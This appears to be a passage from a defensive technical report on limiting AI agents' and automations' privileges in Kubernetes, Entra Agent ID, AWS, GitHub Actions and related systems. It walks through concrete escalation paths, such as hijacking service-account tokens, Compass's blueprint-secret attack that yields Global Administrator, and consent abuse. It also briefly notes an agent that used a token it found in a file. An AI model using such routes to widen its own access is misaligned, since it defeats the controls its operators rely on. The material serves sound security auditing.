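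In Kubernetes, if no member of a group has a right, the members can never gain it by editing roles. The starting permissions alone therefore determine whether a right will spread through role edits, although no algorithm can decide this for every system.

The proof limits the permissions of the group as a whole, but one member may still gain permissions from another. Suppose a logging bot can read logs, a cleanup bot can delete old programs, and both can create bindings. The cleanup bot can give the logging bot a role that allows deletion. The logging bot can then do both jobs, although the two bots together can do no more than before.

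If *G* contains a single automation, its own role edits can never give it a new permission, so the strict form of the invariant holds for role edits. If that automation is an AI agent that could persuade another program to create a binding for it, that program belongs in *G* too. Role edits can then give the agent at most the permissions in *U*₀.

### Ways to gain access without editing a role

Suppose our company moves its customer function to Kubernetes and gives the release workflow the built-in "edit" role in the "shop" namespace. This role doesn't allow the workflow to change roles or bindings, but it does allow it to create pods, the units in which Kubernetes runs programs. A pod can run under any service account in its namespace. Suppose also that a backup tool in the shop namespace has a service account that can read Secrets throughout the cluster.

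1. The workflow creates a pod and names the backup tool's service account as the one to use.
2. Kubernetes checks that the workflow may create pods in the shop namespace. It does not compare the service account's permissions with the workflow's.
3. Kubernetes gives the pod a token for the service account, as it does by default.
4. The workflow's code in the pod uses the token to read every Secret in the cluster, and some of them may hold credentials for stronger accounts.

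Nobody edited a role, so the proof still holds, but the workflow has gained access to every Secret. The same thing happens on AWS when an automation changes the code of a function that already has a role. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* advises administrators to treat boundaries within a namespace as weak and to put programs that need different levels of trust in separate namespaces. Moving the backup tool to its own namespace would prevent the workflow from gaining access this way.

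The same guide lists other permissions that let their holder act as someone else or change what others do:

| Permission | What the holder can gain |
|---|---|
| Read, list or watch Secrets | The contents of those Secrets, including service account credentials |
| Impersonate | The rights of the users whom the holder may impersonate |
| Create and approve certificate requests for the cluster's API | A certificate in any name, including that of a Kubernetes system component |
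| Create tokens for service accounts | The ability to sign in as those accounts |
| Get access to a server's "proxy" interface | The ability to run commands in every pod on that server |
| Control an admission webhook, a program that inspects changes before Kubernetes stores them | Sight of every object that passes through it, and in some cases the power to alter it |

Several of these permissions allow more than their names suggest. Listing Secrets returns their contents as well as their names. "Get" access is normally read-only, but on the proxy interface it is enough to run commands, which bypass the audit log.

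Even after a binding passes its check, an automation can gain access through it by creating an account that the binding already covers. If a company deletes a user but leaves her bindings in place, anyone who can create accounts can gain her rights by creating one with the same name. Similarly, if a company binds a role to all the service accounts in a namespace, any service account that an automation later creates there will receive the role too.

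The induction is still useful if the auditor applies it to every identity the workflow could come to control through pods, Secrets, tokens and other routes. She can find these identities with the kind of search that finds takeovers on AWS. If the search pools their permissions, as though one identity held them all, then moving a permission from one to another cannot open a new takeover. If none of them also holds escalate or bind, role edits cannot add to the pooled permissions, and the search has found everything the workflow can reach by the methods it covers.

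### Exceptions for the first administrator and for onboarding

The rule that users can grant only permissions they already hold would stop anyone from granting the first permissions in a new cluster, because nobody would hold any. Kubernetes solves this with a built-in group, system:masters, whose members have full rights from the start. The first administrator signs in with a credential for this group and creates the initial roles and bindings.

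This exception continues after setup. Members of system:masters bypass every RBAC check, and an administrator cannot revoke their rights by removing bindings. The Kubernetes project advises against adding users to the group. None of the limits described here would apply to an automation with a system:masters credential, so the company should store the credential where no automation can read it.

An onboarding workflow that gives new developers access needs a smaller exception, because otherwise it must hold every permission it grants, which is more than its own work requires. In Kubernetes, for example, an administrator can let a user bind three named roles, "admin", "edit" and "view", in a single namespace, so the user can grant these roles without having them.

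But the example does not restrict who receives the roles, so the user could bind the admin role to himself. An onboarding workflow with the same permission could do the same, so its ceiling would have to include administration of that namespace. The bind verb limits which roles the workflow can grant, but a separate control has to stop it from granting them to itself.

### Microsoft's limits on AI agents

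Kubernetes does not restrict which permissions an administrator may give an automation. A cluster administrator can bind cluster-admin to every service account in the cluster with one command, though the documentation strongly discourages it. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, which became generally available on May 1, 2026, gives AI agents their own type of identity in Entra ID. No one, including an administrator, can grant certain permissions to identities of that type.

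Microsoft explains that many powerful functions in Entra ID "assume a human administrator with careful intent". An agent with the same rights works quickly and at scale, and might delete users or change security settings. Denying agents these rights also reduces the risk that they raise their own access.

The limits cover two kinds of grant. The first is directory roles, which give administrative powers over users, applications and Microsoft's online services. An agent cannot be a Global Administrator (who controls the whole directory), Privileged Role Administrator or User Administrator. It also cannot join a group that may hold directory roles. Microsoft's documentation says that agents can have only lower-privileged roles, but its list of permitted roles has more than 80 entries, including Exchange Administrator, SharePoint Administrator and AI Administrator.

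The second kind is permission to use Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach a company's directory, email and files. Microsoft published a list of about 60 Graph permissions that agents could not have while Agent ID was in preview. They include permissions to manage all applications, change any user's account and read all files. An administrator cannot override the list by consenting. According to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users*, Graph returns an error if someone tries to grant a blocked permission to an agent identity.

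Agents can still have narrower permissions, such as reading the mailbox of a user who agrees to it. They can also have some broad ones. In Microsoft's example, an agent that draws up organisation charts may read every user's profile but could not get permission to change them.

### What the list misses

In 2026, Compass Security tried to assign 1,041 permissions from 79 services to agent identities. Entra ID blocked 97 and allowed 944. The proportion allowed is a poor measure of risk, because many permissions are harmless. But Compass rated six of the allowed Graph permissions as dangerous, meaning they could help an attacker take over a company's whole directory (its "tenant"). None of the six appears on Microsoft's preview list.

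Microsoft blocks agents from receiving Application.ReadWrite.All, which lets its holder manage every application in the tenant, but allows Application.ReadUpdate.All. The dangerous part of the blocked permission is the ability to add a new secret to an existing application and then sign in as that application, and the allowed permission includes the same ability. If one of the tenant's applications can assign directory roles, an agent with Application.ReadUpdate.All can take it over and assign any role without holding a blocked permission itself.

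Another of the six, RoleAssignmentSchedule.ReadWrite.Directory, is more direct. It can schedule role assignments that start immediately and never expire. Microsoft allows it but blocks RoleManagement.ReadWrite.Directory, which can assign directory roles. Compass used the allowed permission in a demonstration attack that depends on how Entra ID stores agents' credentials. An agent identity has no secret of its own and signs in through a template called a blueprint, which may serve many agents.

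1. The attacker controls the account of a blueprint's owner, who is an ordinary user.
2. As the owner, the attacker adds a secret to the blueprint.
3. The attacker uses the secret to sign in as an agent identity that belongs to the blueprint and holds the scheduling permission.
4. Acting as the agent, the attacker asks Graph to make the owner's account a Global Administrator. Graph did so within about a second.

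Entra ID let the agent make a person a Global Administrator because the list restricts only the roles an agent can hold. It would have refused to give the agent itself that role. An agent could still gain more access by giving the role to any user account whose password it had.

Compass also found no restriction on Azure resource roles. It could give an agent the Owner role, which allows the Azure escalation paths described earlier. Microsoft's documentation recommends Azure roles for agents that need cloud resources and advises administrators to limit each role to the resource the agent needs.

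These tests took about two weeks, and Compass warns that the product was changing quickly. The researchers did not consider Conditional Access, a separate feature that can block an agent's sign-in. A company that used it might have stopped the demonstration attack at step 3.

Semperis, which sells identity security software, tested agent users, the optional accounts that let an agent have a mailbox or join a chat. Microsoft says these accounts cannot have privileged administrator roles, a restriction meant to prevent escalation. Semperis could still assign them three of the 32 roles that Entra ID marks as privileged. Two of these roles give read-only access to a great deal of data. The third is AI Administrator, which in Compass's tests could add secrets to any blueprint. If the role works the same way when an agent holds it, that agent could take over every other agent identity in the tenant.

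### One consent for many identities

Administrators can also approve permissions once for a blueprint, and every agent identity made from that blueprint can then inherit them. This saves repeated approvals, but administrators are approving the blueprint rather than each identity that receives the permissions. A blueprint can always create new agent identities, and they can inherit the approved permissions without anyone consenting again.

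Compass showed how an attacker in one company could use this against another. The attacker creates a blueprint in its own tenant, marks Graph permissions as inheritable and sends an administrator at another company a link asking for consent. If the administrator accepts, the attacker can use the blueprint to create an agent identity inside the victim's tenant. In the demonstration, the new agent inherited Application.ReadUpdate.All and added a secret to one of the victim's existing applications.

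The list would have prevented this only if it had included that permission. Auditors may also miss the result, because inherited permissions do not appear among those assigned directly to the agent. Researchers at another company, Proofpoint, demonstrated a similar abuse of consent in November 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026).

### A role that reached beyond agents

Microsoft created the Agent ID Administrator role for people who manage agents. *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, by the identity security company Silverfort, describes how holders of the role could also take over the service principal of any application, including those unrelated to agents. A service principal is the identity that an application uses inside a tenant. A role holder could become its owner, add a secret to it and sign in as it. In the demonstration, a test user took over a service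 principal that had the Global Administrator role.

The flaw probably arose because Microsoft built agent identities as a special type of service principal. The role includes permission to change the owners of agent identities, and Silverfort thinks the check did not confirm that the target was an agent identity. Semperis explains that a special type inherits the functions of the type it is built on, so every part of the system that handles service principals has to recognise agent identities and apply the right limits. A failure in one part is enough to allow privilege escalation.

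Silverfort reported the flaw on March 1, 2026, and Microsoft finished rolling out a fix on April 9. Entra ID now blocks an Agent ID Administrator from changing the owner of a service principal that is not an agent. Few companies had assigned the role before the fix, so the flaw probably did little harm. An agent could not have exploited it by holding the role, because the role is not on Microsoft's list of roles for agents. But an ordinary automation that had been given the role to create and manage agents could have made itself a Global Administrator.

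In the same research, Silverfort found at least one privileged service principal in about 99% of the customer tenants it examined. An agent with permission to add secrets to applications could therefore probably take over a privileged identity in most companies, although some service principals have no application in the same tenant to which the agent could add a secret.

### What Microsoft has changed since

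Microsoft says that its lists of permitted roles and permissions will change, and one change has already relaxed the limits. According to EntraDiff's *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, the documentation used to bar agents from having custom roles, which a company assembles from individual permissions. It now allows custom roles but still prohibits privileged roles. A list of role names cannot show which permissions a custom role contains, so the protection now depends more on which permissions Entra ID accepts in an agent's custom role.

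There is little sign that Microsoft has closed the gaps that Compass found. In *Entra Agent IDs*, a November guide for administrators, Bertram (2026) still writes that the permission list covers only part of Graph and that the restrictions on agents do not cover Azure roles.

Copilot Studio used to give its agents ordinary service principals, which the restrictions on agent identities do not cover. In September 2026, Microsoft began automatically moving these agents to Agent ID, where the restrictions apply. A developer can still register an agent as an ordinary application, though Microsoft advises against it, and Entra ID then applies its usual rules for applications.

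### A relative rule and a fixed list

The Kubernetes rule doesn't require anyone to decide which permissions are dangerous. If a new version of Kubernetes adds a powerful permission, the rule covers it immediately, because a user who lacks the permission cannot grant it. Microsoft, by contrast, has to notice each new Graph permission and judge whether it belongs on the list.

That judgement is hard because a permission can be dangerous for what it leads to. Let *F* be the set of permissions that agents must never have. A block on everything in *F* achieves its purpose only if, for every agent *a*,

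Reach(*a*) ∩ *F* = ∅.

Microsoft therefore has to block every permission or combination of permissions that could lead to one in *F*. Whether Application.ReadUpdate.All leads to *F* depends on which applications a company has. A list that is safe for every company would have to block it even for those whose applications are harmless.

The list has an advantage over the relative rule when the person granting a permission is willing to grant too much. In Kubernetes, an administrator who wants to get a pilot project working can give an automation full control of the cluster, because she has full control herself. Entra ID will not let her make an agent a Global Administrator. The list also avoids the incentive in Kubernetes to give an onboarding workflow every permission that it hands out.

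A platform could apply both checks. A relative rule would have blocked the final request in Compass's first attack, because the agent was granting the Global Administrator role without holding that role's permissions. Neither check would have stopped an agent that adds a secret to an existing application, because such an agent grants no permission and instead signs in as an identity that already has it.

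## Permission ceilings and credentials that can only narrow

A grant-time check runs only when someone changes a permission, so it does nothing about a dangerous permission already in place. A ceiling applies to every request, so if an automation acquires a permission above its ceiling, through a mistake or an attack, the platform still refuses to let it use that permission. Some credentials for a single run are limited in a similar way, with each carrying no more authority than the credential it came from.

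### How limits combine

An AWS request usually has to pass four tests. The identity's own policies must grant the action, and its permissions boundary, the organisation's policies and the session policy must all allow it. (A session policy is an optional extra limit that a program can set when it takes on a role.) The result is an intersection:

Effective = Granted ∩ Ceiling ∩ Organisation limit ∩ Session limit.

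Suppose a company has a bot that handles orders, and today's run only has to produce a report:

- Granted = {read orders, change orders, delete orders, send email}
- Ceiling = {read orders, change orders, delete orders, write logs}
- Organisation limit = {read orders, change orders, send email, write logs}
- Session limit = {read orders, write logs}

The ceiling removes email, the organisation limit removes deletion, and the session limit removes changes to orders. The bot can only read orders.

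Now suppose the bot finds a way to edit its own policy and grants itself permission to create roles. Its effective permissions stay the same, because the ceiling does not contain that permission. For any permission *p* outside the ceiling,

(Granted ∪ {*p*}) ∩ Ceiling = Granted ∩ Ceiling.

If the bot granted itself every permission, it would gain only the ability to write logs, which all three limits allow. An auditor assessing an automation that might change its own grants should therefore examine the limits, because the automation could grant itself any permission.

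People also widen an automation's permissions. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* warns that teams expand an AI agent's permissions in response to access-denied errors without asking whether the agent should have made the request. A ceiling limits the total access that such changes can give.

An identity with no grants can do nothing, but AWS skips the boundary check for an identity with no boundary. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* notes that removing a boundary can increase what a user may do. An automation that can delete its own boundary therefore has no ceiling in practice.

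### A workflow that has to create roles

Suppose the company with the release workflow adds a setup workflow that creates new Lambda functions. Each function needs its own execution role, so the workflow has to create roles and give them permissions. Without a limit on the permissions it can grant, it could create a role with administrator access.

AWS designed permissions boundaries for this situation. Its launch post, *Delegate permission management to developers by using IAM permissions boundaries*, describes an employee who may create roles only if the roles carry a particular boundary and their names start with a particular prefix. A separate policy lets the employee pass those roles to virtual servers.

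Our company writes a boundary called app-boundary, which allows a function to read and change orders and write logs. It contains no IAM actions. The company then sets three conditions on the setup workflow:

1. It may create a role, or change a role's policies, only if the role carries app-boundary.
2. It may not remove app-boundary from a role, replace it with another boundary or edit app-boundary itself.
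3. It may pass only roles that carry app-boundary.

The permissions boundary, app-boundary, applies to the roles that the workflow creates. It can't also apply to the workflow's own role, because the workflow needs IAM actions that app-boundary doesn't allow. AWS's *When and where to use IAM permissions boundaries* recommends the same arrangement for human developers, partly because developers need long lists of permissions and a boundary can have at most 6,144 characters.

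The workflow can still write a policy that allows everything and attach it to a new role. AWS accepts the policy, but the role can do only what app-boundary contains. Let *P* be the permissions of the workflow's own role and *B* the permissions in app-boundary. With all three conditions in place,

Reach(*a*) ⊆ *P* ∪ *B*,

as long as nothing in *P* or *B* opens some other path. If app-boundary let roles update the code of any function, for example, the workflow could create a role that puts code into the customer function and acts as its execution role. The company should therefore run the search for takeovers on everything in the boundary. AWS's *How to let builders create IAM resources while improving security and agility* advises making boundaries broad so that many applications can share one. This saves work, but it also extends the reach of every automation that can create roles under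 the boundary.

The same post sets up these controls for developers and pipelines and then tries to escalate in three ways:

- The tester tries to rewrite the policy on the developer's own role, and AWS refuses.
- The tester creates a new policy that allows everything. AWS permits this, because the tester files it among the applications' policies, which developers may create. AWS then refuses the attempt to attach it to the developer's role, so the policy has no effect.
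- The tester gives a function's role permission to create storage buckets, which the boundary does not contain. AWS accepts the change, then refuses when the function tries to create a bucket.

None of these tests tries to pass an existing role, so they do not check the third condition.

### The path that opens without each condition

Without the first condition, the setup workflow could create a role with no boundary, attach an administrator policy to it and name itself in the role's trust policy. It could then assume the role directly. Limits on role passing would not prevent this, because the workflow would not pass the role to anything.

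The first condition also has to cover existing roles. If the company required the boundary only on new roles, the workflow could attach an administrator policy to its own role. If the company forgot about trust policies, the workflow could add itself to the list of identities allowed to assume the administrator role. AWS lets a company require a particular boundary for all of these actions, but the company has to write the condition for each one.

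Without the second condition, the workflow could create a role with app-boundary and an administrator policy, which gains it nothing at first, and then remove the boundary. If it could replace the boundary but not remove it, it could choose one that allows everything. It could also edit app-boundary, which would raise the ceiling of every role that carries it, including the roles of unrelated applications. According to the launch post, companies should let only full administrators change boundaries. Even permission to put app-boundary on existing roles is risky, since the workflow could put it on the administrators' role and lock them out.

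Without the third condition, the workflow could pass an existing administrator role to a new function and run its own code there. This condition is the hardest to write because AWS offers no way to check a role's boundary when someone passes the role. The company therefore has to identify the bounded roles by name, tag or path (a folder-like prefix).

Names and paths are safer than tags for limiting which roles the workflow can pass. AWS does not let anyone change a role's name or path after creation, so the workflow could not move the administrator role into the permitted group. But a workflow with permission to tag roles could put the right tag on the administrator role and then pass it. AWS cannot check for a boundary on tagging requests either.

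An administrator could still accidentally make privilege escalation possible by creating a role without a permissions boundary under the permitted name or path. This is less likely with a path, because the AWS web console cannot set paths.

### Limits on a whole organisation

A permissions boundary limits only the identity it is attached to, so an automation can escape its boundary by taking over an identity that has none. A company that groups its AWS accounts into an organisation can also use service control policies, which cap the permissions of every user and role in an account. According to AWS's *Service control policies (SCPs)*, they apply even to the root user, the account's original login with full access.

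Companies can attach these policies to the whole organisation, to groups of accounts or to single accounts. AWS's *SCP evaluation* explains that every level from the organisation down to the account must allow an action. An administrator within the account cannot restore a permission that a higher level withholds.

Suppose our company uses such a policy to forbid everyone in the production account from turning off its logs. If the setup workflow made itself an administrator there, it still could not turn the logs off. It also could not edit the policy, because the company manages these policies from a separate management account. The ceiling therefore meets the second condition of the bounded invariant even after the workflow has gained every permission its own account can give.

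Service control policies don't affect users and roles in the management account, so an automation that runs there has no such ceiling. They also don't limit service-linked roles, which AWS services use for their own work. Turning the feature off detaches every service control policy in the organisation, so anyone who can do this can lift the ceiling for all of the company's accounts at once. Turning it back on does not reattach the policies.

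An account could also escape its limits by leaving the organisation. AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* contains a policy, with a statement labelled "BlockOrgEscape", that stops users from taking their account out. Those users cannot change the policy. A company that writes its own policies needs a similar rule, because otherwise an automation with permission to take its account out of the organisation could remove its own limits.

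### Grants that a boundary does not limit

Some AWS resources, including storage buckets and stored secrets, have their own policies that list who may use them. Within a single account, such a policy can give an identity access that the identity's permissions boundary does not include.

AWS gives the example of Nikhil, one of the users that Zhang creates. Nikhil's boundary does not mention Secrets Manager, the AWS service for storing passwords and keys, but he can still read a secret if the policy on that secret names him and allows it. A similar policy on the company's log bucket would not give him access, because his boundary explicitly denies it, and on AWS an explicit denial in any policy overrides every grant.

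Whether a boundary blocks such a grant by leaving the action out depends on whom the resource's policy names, as AWS (2025) explains:

| The resource's policy names | Does leaving the action out of the boundary block access? |
|---|---|
| A user | No |
| A role | Yes |
| One session of a role | No |
| Everyone, with a condition that selects the role | No |

A session is a single use of a role, with its own temporary credentials. Session policies have the same gap as boundaries. The formula for effective permissions within an account therefore needs another term. Let Direct be the grants for which the table's answer is "no". Then

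Effective = Organisation limit ∩ (Direct ∪ (Granted ∩ Ceiling ∩ Session limit)),

minus anything that a policy explicitly denies. The organisation limit still applies to direct grants, because AWS checks it before it considers the resource's policy.

An automation could use this gap. Suppose app-boundary leaves out permission to read secrets but includes permission to edit their policies. The setup workflow creates a function whose role has the editing permission. The function's code then edits the policy of the secret that holds the database password to grant its own session access, and reads the password. To prevent this, app-boundary should explicitly deny access to the company's important secrets. It should also leave out permission to edit resources' policies, since a role with that permission could open other resources to itself or to someone else.

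### GitHub's job tokens

A boundary limits an identity for as long as the identity exists, whereas GitHub's job token expires when its job ends. A job on GitHub's own machines can run for at most six hours, so its token lasts no longer than that. A job on a customer's machine can run for days, but its token expires after at most 24 hours.

To set the token's permissions, GitHub starts with the default that administrators set for the repository or organisation. It then applies the settings in the workflow file, first those for the whole workflow and then those for the job. If the file lists any permissions, GitHub sets all unlisted ones to none. Finally, for a pull request from a fork, it reduces any write permissions to read-only.

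The default token used to have broad write access. GitHub later made read-only the default for new organisations but left existing ones unchanged, so an older organisation may still have the broader setting.

Anyone who can edit the workflow file can request write access in it, and GitHub will include that access in the next run's token even if the default is read-only. The default is therefore not a ceiling, although a job can't widen the token it already has.

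The rule for forks works better as a limit because GitHub applies it last. If a stranger forks a public repository, edits the workflow file to request write access and opens a pull request, the run still gets a read-only token. However, administrators of private repositories can choose to send write tokens to runs from forks, and `pull_request_target` workflows can also receive them.

Workflows can also call other workflows, which lets several teams share one set of release steps. A called workflow can lower the permissions it receives but not raise them. GitHub's *Reusable workflows* gives the example of a workflow A that calls B, which calls C. If A's token can only read packages, neither B nor C can have permission to write them. Writing P(A) for the permissions of A's token,

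P(A) ⊇ P(B) ⊇ P(C).

This holds whoever wrote B and C, so a team can call another team's workflow without the called workflow gaining a stronger job token.

A job can escape this rule if it starts a separate workflow instead of calling one. To prevent loops, GitHub usually doesn't start workflows in response to events that a job causes with its own token, but it makes an exception for two "dispatch" events, which exist to start workflows. The new run gets its own token, with permissions set in its own workflow file, so a job with a weak token can start a workflow with a strong one. As with ServiceNow's subflows, an auditor has to check what the stronger workflow lets its caller choose.

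### Passing on narrower credentials

GitHub's rule for called workflows is an example of attenuation, which means passing on authority in a form that can be narrowed but never widened. If each credential in a chain allows at most what the one before it did, the last allows at most what the first did, however long the chain is and however the programs in between behave.

Session policies can narrow a role's permissions. Suppose a company's dispatcher program starts a new copy of an AI agent to answer each customer's questions. The dispatcher can take on a role that can read every customer's files, with a session policy that allows only that customer's files, and give the resulting credentials to the agent. The agent then can't read other customers' files unless a resource's policy names its session directly.

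AWS recommends giving agents short-lived credentials with session policies and setting a boundary on every agent's role. It advises against letting an agent take on the role of the user it works for, because the agent would have all of that user's permissions for the whole session.

The limit works only if the agent cannot assume the dispatcher's role itself, because anyone who can assume a role can do so again without the session policy. In our release workflow, for example, the step that signs in to AWS could add a session policy that allows only updates to one function. But other steps in the same job can request a signed token from GitHub and use it to start a new session with all of the deploy role's permissions. The session policy would therefore protect against a mistake in the deployment script, but not against malware in the build.

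In token exchange, a server decides how much authority a new token carries. A program presents a token, and the server issues another one for a particular service, perhaps with fewer permissions or a shorter life. OAuth, a widely used family of standards for access tokens, includes a standard form of this exchange but does not require the new token to be narrower, so the exchange reduces authority only if the server enforces that rule. The release workflow's sign-in to AWS is also a token exchange, but it doesn't narrow anything because GitHub's signed token gives no direct access to AWS resources. The deploy role's trust policy and permissions set the limit there.

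### Why a macaroon's holder cannot remove a restriction

Macaroons are tokens whose authority any holder can narrow without contacting a server. Researchers at Google and elsewhere introduced them in the early 2010s. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2017) presents them as an improvement on web cookies, which are easy to steal and carry broad authority. A macaroon contains a list of restrictions, called caveats.

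The design uses HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and produces a short code, here called a signature. Nobody can compute the signature for a new message without the key, or work out the key from signatures they have seen.

Suppose a storage service holds a secret key *k* and issues a macaroon for the company's invoices. Three agents then use it:

1. The service picks an identifier *id* and computes *s*₀ = HMAC(*k*, *id*). It gives *id* and *s*₀ to the first agent.
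2. The first agent adds the caveat *c*₁, "read only". It uses the old signature as the key for the new one, so *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₁). It sends the second agent *id*, *c*₁ and *s*₁, but keeps *s*₀.
3. The second agent adds *c*₂, "before 17:00", and computes *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *c*₂). It sends the third agent *id*, both caveats and *s*₂.
4. The third agent presents all of this to the service. The service knows *k*, so it can recompute *s*₀, *s*₁ and *s*₂ in turn. If its result matches the signature it received, it checks that the request meets both caveats.

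Suppose the third agent tries to work after 17:00 by deleting *c*₂ from the list. The service will then require the signature *s*₁. The agent has only *s*₂, and it cannot invert HMAC to recover *s*₁, the key that produced *s*₂. If it deletes *c*₁ instead, the service will require HMAC(*s*₀, *c*₂), which the agent cannot compute without *s*₀. Changing the wording of a caveat fails for the same reason.

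The agent can add a caveat *c*₃ by computing *s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, *c*₃), because it already has the key, *s*₂. Adding the caveat "may also write" would not let it write, because the service requires a request to meet every caveat, and *c*₁ still forbids writing. The service must also refuse any macaroon with a caveat it does not recognize, since ignoring a caveat has the same effect as removing it.

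A holder can remove a caveat from a macaroon only by breaking HMAC or obtaining an earlier signature, though Hacking, Distributed (2014) calls removal impossible. López-Alt (2013) gives formal security definitions for macaroons that cover this construction.

The agents that added the caveats had the earlier signatures and could have kept them. The second agent could send *s*₁ to the third, which would free the third agent from the time limit. A caveat therefore restricts those who receive the narrowed macaroon, but not the agent that narrowed it. Anyone who steals a macaroon can also use it within its caveats, which is a reason to add a short expiry time.

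Madden (2024) describes how macaroons can work with OAuth, using caveats to limit scope, audience and expiry. If a macaroon contains several expiry times, the service uses the earliest. Madden cites the lack of a formal standard as a reason not to use macaroons.

### The same rule for Linux processes

Linux has a similar rule for running programs. A process can normally gain rights by starting a program that has more of them. For example, the sudo command lets approved users act as the administrator ("root"). Its file is marked to run as root no matter who starts it, and sudo then checks whether the user is allowed to make the request before carrying it out.

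A process can give up this ability by setting a flag called no_new_privs on itself. After that, starting a program can't give the process any rights it couldn't already use. If the process starts sudo, Linux ignores the mark on the file and runs sudo with the caller's ordinary rights, so sudo fails. Every process that the flagged process starts inherits the flag, and no process can clear it.

The company could set this flag before its release workflow runs the build. On GitHub's Linux machines, jobs can use sudo without a password, so malware in a package could otherwise become root and search the memory of other processes for credentials. Kubernetes offers the flag as a setting for containers.

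The flag covers only rights gained by starting a program, so a process that is already root when it sets the flag stays root. The flag also doesn't stop a process from acting through a more privileged program that is already running. If the build can send commands to Docker, which usually runs as root and starts containers, it can start a container with access to the whole disk. The build process gains no right that the flag forbids, but Docker acts as a confused deputy by using its own rights on the build's behalf.

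### When a run can fetch a stronger credential

Narrowing one credential does not limit a run that can get another. Let P(*k*) be the permissions that come with a credential *k*. If a run can obtain the credentials *k*₁ to *k*ₙ, then

P(*k*₁) ∪ … ∪ P(*k*ₙ) ⊆ Reach(*a*).

Suppose the release workflow has a read-only job token, but the repository also stores a developer's personal access token that can write to all of the company's repositories. Malware in a step that receives the personal token can use it to write to any of those repositories, even though the job token is read-only.

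Companies have practical reasons to store such tokens. GitHub tells customers to use a personal access token or another method when a job runs for more than 24 hours. When a workflow needs permissions that job tokens can't have, GitHub suggests a stored personal token or a token from a GitHub App, an integration with its own permissions. In either case, the company gets around the job token's limit by giving the run a stronger credential.

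The same problem weakens GitHub's rule for called workflows. In a March 2026 roadmap, GitHub (2026) acknowledged that a secret could apply to a whole repository or organisation and that credentials passed broadly into reusable workflows by default. A called workflow could not raise its job token's permissions, but its caller might pass it a much more powerful secret. GitHub planned to tie secrets to particular branches, environments or workflows, so that a modified workflow would not receive them. It also planned to stop letting everyone with write access to a repository manage its secrets. These restrictions would reduce the number of runs that can get a secret, but malware in the approved workflow could still take it.

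The agent at PocketOS used a token it found in a file, which would not have appeared on a list of the credentials the company had given it. An auditor therefore has to check every credential a run can obtain, whether by reading files and stored secrets or by requesting sign-in tokens. If any of those credentials allows more than the run's ceiling, the company should narrow it or move it out of the run's reach. If some work needs the stronger credential, the company can keep it in a separate program that performs one specific action when the run requests it.

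## Giving privileged writes, approvals and workflow edits to a separate identity

GitHub Agentic Workflows keeps write permissions in a separate job from the coding agent. A team describes a task in plain English, such as sorting bug reports, and the agent carries it out inside GitHub Actions. The agent can read the repository but not change it. To request a change, it records the request, and the separate job, which has its own permissions, decides whether to carry it out. GitHub made the tool generally available on October 28, 2026 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*).

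### One run from request to write

Suppose our company adds an agent that investigates failed releases. When a developer opens an issue (a bug report or request on GitHub) about a failure, the agent reads the code, comments on the issue and proposes a fix in a pull request. GitHub's *Security Architecture* and GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) describe such a run in stages. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way for agents to call tools.)

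1. A first job checks that the person who opened the issue may trigger the workflow. It also cleans the issue's text, for example by removing links to untrusted sites.
2. The agent starts in another job with a read-only token. It needs a credential to reach its language model, but a separate program holds that credential and forwards the agent's calls.
3. The agent calls one tool to request a comment and another to request a pull request. Each tool checks that the request has the right fields and adds it to a file as a line of structured data. Nothing changes on GitHub yet.
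4. The agent ends. GitHub stores the file as an artifact, along with a patch that contains the agent's code changes.
5. A second AI agent, which also has no write permissions, searches the artifact for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds any, the run normally stops here.
6. A separate job reads the requests, validates them and makes the changes with its own write permissions.

In step 6, the write job checks the fields, counts the requests, cleans the text, removes links to unapproved sites and checks which repository each request targets, in that order. Only a request that passes every check reaches GitHub. If the agent exceeds a limit, the job rejects every request of that type, so if an agent is allowed to open three issues and requests four, none are opened.

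A team can set the AI check in step 5 to warn instead of stopping the run. The write job then adds a warning to changes that people can review afterwards, such as a new issue. The job also turns a push to an existing branch into a new pull request, and refuses actions such as merging.

### Four requirements for the separation

GitHub numbers the main requirements AR1 to AR4. Let P(*j*) be the permissions of job *j*, and let *W* be the set of all permissions to change things on GitHub.

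AR1 requires that the agent's job has no write permissions in any workflow:

P(agent job) ∩ *W* = ∅.

An automated check reads the compiled workflow files and looks for write permissions in the agent's job.

AR2 requires that every operation *o* the agent requests travels to the write job through GitHub's artifact storage:

channel(*o*) = artifact storage.

GitHub rules out environment variables, network connections and shared folders in favor of artifact storage, because artifact storage logs access and makes tampering evident. Reviewers verify AR2 by reading the code that builds the workflows.

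AR3 requires that each write job *j* has only the permissions that its operations need:

P(*j*) = ⋃ needs(*o*), taken over every operation *o* that *j* performs.

A job that only creates issues can write issues but not pull requests. GitHub verifies this through code review and a program that computes the necessary permissions.

AR4 requires that the agent cannot obtain a write job's credentials at any time *t* during its run:

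Cred(agent, *t*) ∩ Cred(write jobs) = ∅.

Verifying AR4 requires a manual audit of every channel through which a credential could leak, including files, logs and the network.

AR4 is the hardest requirement to verify. The others give little protection without it, because an agent with the write job's credentials could bypass that job. The automated check for AR1 can run after every change, but it covers only the permissions listed in a workflow file, so it would not find a personal access token that a developer had left in the repository. A related rule forbids the agent from holding any credential that can write to GitHub, but GitHub's listed checks for that rule cover only the workflow file and the job's own token.

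In September 2026, GitHub added a threat that the audit must also cover. A program with a GitHub token searches the agent's working folder for the right copy of a repository, and the agent could plant misleading Git settings there. GitHub now requires the program to consult a list written before the run and search the folder only if the list has no suitable entry. The specification is still a working draft, and it sets out what the software must do but doesn't show that it always does so.

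A workflow can also satisfy AR1 and still have power outside GitHub. GitHub lets an agentic workflow request signed tokens for logging in to a cloud provider, because these tokens cannot change a repository. Our company's AWS account exchanges such a token for the deploy role's credentials. If the role's trust policy accepted tokens from the agent's workflow, that workflow could replace the customer function's code without using a write job. The company should make the deploy role accept tokens only from the release workflow.

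If the four requirements hold and the agent can obtain no other credential,

Reach(*a*) ⊆ *R* ∪ *D*,

where *R* is what the agent can read and *D* is everything the write jobs would do at its request. An auditor then has to work out how large *D* is.

### Choosing the target of a request

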